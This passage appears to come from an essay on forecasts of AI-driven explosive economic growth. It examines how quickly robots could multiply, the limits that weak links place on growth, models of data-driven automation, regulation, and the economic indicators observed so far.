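Equipment is thus the likely bottleneck once AI workers are plentiful. The industrial explosion is a forecast of how quickly robots could supply that equipment. Davidson and Hadshar expect the explosion to begin with AI systems directing human workers. They estimate that better instructions would double each worker's output, better management would triple each firm's output, and people leaving desk jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. That estimate seems high, because the best firms owe part of their lead to better machines and locations, which other firms could not gain through better instructions.

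Robots would then take over the physical work. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it.

One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Davidson and Hadshar print both figures in billions, but that cannot be right, since TSMC's three chip plants in Arizona alone cost more than $65 billion. The slip does not affect the answer, which depends only on the ratio:

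5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

They expect AI control to make factories two to four times as productive, which shortens the doubling time to about a year or less.

But factories also need mines, power stations, roads and warehouses, which are not included in the ratio. Jones and Tonetti's figure for the whole American economy is 2.5 years, and even that assumes that people consume nothing and invest everything. If they invested half of output, capital would grow by 15% a year and double in five years. It would double in 2.3 years if AI also made capital twice as productive, and in 1.2 years if AI made it four times as productive. The number of robots could grow faster than total capital for a while if equipment that now makes other things were used to make robots.

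The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot's work could pay for its construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much by working day and night at the pace of an excellent worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

But that price assumes that the factory has years in which to recover its own cost. If manufacturers normally spread the cost over ten years and the robots must double in T years, the factory's cost per robot rises by a factor of 10/T. Treating the whole price as factory cost gives

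240,000 × T = 100,000 × 10/T

so T is about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that half the price pays for human office work that AI would do almost free, and that this halves the doubling time to about a year. In the equation it shortens it only to 1.4 years, because a faster doubling makes the factory more expensive again. The robots' earnings are also uncertain. The first few thousand could earn as much as people do, but a billion robots would compete with one another and drive wages down unless equipment and demand grew just as fast.

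Both methods therefore give a first doubling time of one to a few years under favourable conditions. Davidson and Hadshar point out that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. Those industries were small when they grew that fast, so they could draw on suppliers built to serve other industries. If robots used 1% of the world's copper and their number doubled every year, they would need all of it in less than seven years. After that, they could multiply no faster than mines expanded. Substitutes would help, but an industry that large would face similar problems with bearings, motors and power lines. Building a complex factory usually takes one to two years, and opening a mine often takes longer.

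The robot workforce would also start small. Manufacturers have so far made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Even if that number doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach 100 million, which is still fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

### From years to weeks

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as production makes robots cheaper. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern known as an experience curve. Halving the cost takes one to ten doublings in chemicals and two to ten in energy. Davidson and Hadshar use three for the whole economy and expect between one and five for robots.

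If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, and the next three take nine months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, which is a finite-time singularity, so something has to set a minimum doubling time.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the shortest time in which a robot population could double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build anything else. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. They conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable bound on how fast robots could multiply. The comparison makes fast doubling look easier than it would be for robots, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, while a robot industry would have to start from ore and sunlight and also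 make the machines that make its parts.

They estimate that sunlight could power about 10^14 humanoid robots on Earth, a billion times as many as there are now. Reaching that number would take about 30 doublings. The table shows how long these would take if each needed at least six weeks, the rats' doubling time.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 5 years |
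|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 13 years |
| 3 | 8 years | 31 years |
| 5 | 11 years | 49 years |
| No improvement | 30 years | 150 years |

The biological limit hardly affects these totals. It adds less than two years if the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The totals depend far more on the first few doublings, when robots would still rely on ordinary factories, mines and power grids.

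Experience curves are also less reliable than they look in the table. Costs fell over decades in which researchers, suppliers and customers had time to learn, so nobody knows whether producing the same quantity in one year would lower costs as much. The figure for the whole economy comes from Bloom and colleagues, who measured doublings of research effort, not production. Davidson and Hadshar add that a single kind of equipment with a poor experience curve could hold back the rest.

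### Weak links

Many economists doubt that automation will ever be complete enough for these loops to run unhindered. Michael Kremer, whose work on population appeared earlier, named a theory of production after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One bad part ruined a machine whose other parts worked. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such parts weak links. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

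Weak links also change how people spend their money. As televisions become cheaper to make while child care takes as much labor as before, televisions take up a smaller share of spending and child care a larger one. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The fastest-improving industries therefore count for less and less in overall growth. Charles Jones, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, writes that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

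Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output could rise if AI made a share x of the economy infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

gain = (1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of the American economy. Automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the software example to argue that AI's effect on growth will stay modest for many years.

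Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same model and get far larger gains. They let the people and equipment freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by a further 1/(1 − x).

| Share automated | σ = 0.3, nothing moves | σ = 0.3, everything moves | σ = 0.5, nothing moves | σ = 0.5, everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
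| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

The truth must lie between the two assumptions. A programmer can retrain as an electrician, though perhaps not a very good one, but an office block cannot become a copper mine. If AI automates a third of the economy, the two assumptions imply gains of 19% and about 80%, and neither would bring explosive growth unless it arrived within two or three years. If AI automates 95%, they imply a 3.6-fold gain and a 72-fold gain. The 72-fold gain would mean growth of 30% a year even if it took 16 years to arrive.

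Partial automation could therefore cause a burst of explosive growth without producing a singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu apply this to work that customers want people to do. Chess fans still pay to watch human champions, although computers play better. If a quarter of all tasks had to stay human for this reason and σ were one third, automating the rest would raise output eightfold.

Most of the gain also comes at the end. Suppose AI takes over another 1% of today's tasks every year, σ is 0.5, and freed workers and equipment move easily. Output rises fourfold in the first 50 years, or 2.8% a year. It also rises fourfold in the five years when automation goes from 90% to 95%, or 32% a year. Slow growth early in automation therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth later. But the last tasks may also be the hardest, in which case automation would slow down just as automating each task became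 more valuable.

### Will automation reach the last tasks?

In an earlier study of AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones warned that bottlenecks could hold growth back but accepted that full automation of both production and research could make it explosive, according to Jones and Tonetti's summary. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also estimate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, even with machines improving at the same speed. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks, so faster progress on tasks they already do may add little.

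These estimates depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what they measured, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The direction of the argument is plausible without the numbers, but forecasts that rely on them should have wide margins of error.

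Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary widely with their assumptions about AI. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry and every task is eventually automated, income goes to infinity around 2060. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. They consider several values for the share of tasks that machines can never do, because they cannot infer it from past data.

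Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in their fastest case is 13% in 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because it predicts that automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider dispute to weak links. Economists treat these as serious constraints on growth, so they can foresee output only 4% higher by 2040, while AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within years.

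The lowest forecasts do not consider AI that replaces people in most work. Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, AI would have raised productivity by less than 1% under Acemoglu's forecast and by about 7% under Aghion and Bunel's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* equates a century of progress in a decade with growth of about 13% a year.

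In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) explain that low estimates are generally based only on the abilities of recent models, such as GPT-4, while high ones assume AI that can do nearly everything. Acemoglu's estimate may therefore be sound for the tools it covers but have little bearing on an economy of robots.

### A model that reaches infinity

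Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe how machines could take over the last tasks left to people by learning from how people do them. Doing a task produces data, such as a video of an operation or records of a lawyer's past cases. AI systems become more productive by training on this data, and companies switch a task to machines as soon as that is cheaper. But returns to data diminish. In one simulation, doubling the data for a task makes machines only 15% more productive at it.

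With a fixed amount of capital, automation then starts quickly but becomes very slow. At those returns, the total elapsed time must eventually grow 16-fold for the share of tasks left to people to halve. Farboodi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to scarce computing power, which companies use where it is most productive while keeping people for the rest.

Growth becomes explosive once companies can also build more capital. More capital means more output, which leaves more data, which makes all capital more productive. If output per unit of capital rises with output even slightly, as Y^ω with ω above zero, the growth equation becomes roughly

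dY/dt = s Y^(1 + ω)

where s is the share invested. This is hyperbolic growth, and it happens even if σ is below 1, because weak links disappear as machines learn the tasks.

The result depends on four assumptions: data never loses its value, machines can do every task given enough data, their productivity has no ceiling, and companies can keep adding capital. Each may be false. For example, old recordings of factory work are less useful after the product changes, and no amount of data lets a furnace melt steel with less energy than melting requires. If machines' productivity reached a ceiling, growth would settle at a constant rate, given by the investment formula at the start of this section. That rate could still be above 30%, so explosive growth requires much weaker assumptions than infinite output does.

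### Regulation and the odds

Governments could also keep people in jobs that machines can do. A law might require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or limit the computing power for training AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would be hard to maintain for decades, because countries that relaxed them would gain so much. They compare the rules with Britain's attempts to stop industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smugglers were taking machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had lifted the bans by the 1840s.

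The example fits only partly, because Britain was trying to stop foreigners from using its machines, whereas AI rules would mainly restrict a country's own companies, which are easier to supervise. The American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than 50 years. But supersonic flight offered modest gains to a few travellers, and no government has had to forgo a tenfold rise in income to keep a ban in place.

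Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth. They consider regulation, slow automation, AI that is too unreliable to deploy, and shortages of inputs such as land and energy more serious than most, but think each is unlikely to prevent it. They also use history to roughly estimate the risk of shortages. After the farming era, growth rates rose about 30-fold before slower population growth stopped the acceleration. Counting that as one bottleneck, they get a 40% chance that another appears before growth rises tenfold again, though a single past event is weak support for any percentage. They settle on a lower probability because labour and capital together seem to have returns well above the 0.68 threshold.

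They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson put the probability at one in three or higher under a similar condition, and at about 30% by 2100 without it. He answers the objection that no country has ever grown so fast by pointing out that world growth rates of 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% around 1900 were also unprecedented. The fastest large economies have grown about 10% a year for long periods by copying technology that already existed elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to cause a dramatic but temporary acceleration and finds sustained 30% growth hard to imagine.

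### Signs in the economy so far

If an explosion were close, it should show up in some statistics before it showed up in total output. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests, summarised by Davidson, based on productivity, wages, the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and the price and amount of capital. For example, capital's share of income should rise towards 100% as machines replace labour. On American data up to about 2014, five tests pointed away from an explosion. The other two showed trends towards one, but these were so slow that a simple extrapolation put it around 2100.

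More recent figures for capital's share differ slightly. In Jones and Tonetti's series for private business, the share was 33% in both 1975 and 2000 but 42% by 2023. At the pace since 2000, it would reach 100% around 2170. Automation is only one possible cause of the rise, since weaker competition between companies would also raise profits. Productivity growth, another of Nordhaus's measures, is only about equal to its post-war average.

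These tests would probably give little warning of a sudden change. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, but software is too small a part of the economy for this to show up in national figures. The tests register automation only after it has spread across many industries, and by then growth may already be accelerating.

Electricity does not look like the first obstacle, at least for office work. On Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions, AI workers equal in number to the American labour force would need about 100 million H100 chips, which would cost about $3 trillion and draw some 70 gigawatts, or about 2% of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that all the world's data centres used about 47 gigawatts in 2024, and that their consumption has been growing by about 12% a year. If the human brain does ten times as many operations as Erdil and Besiroglu assume,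 the same AI workforce would need about a fifth of the world's electricity.

Economists have generally not expected such growth. In an expert survey that Davidson cites, every respondent gave at least a 90% chance that world output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, and the mean forecast was 2.1%. But the survey included growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI. Respondents rated their own expertise at six out of ten. Their forecasts are reasonable for an economy that still depends on human labour, but they hardly cover the case where machines do the work.
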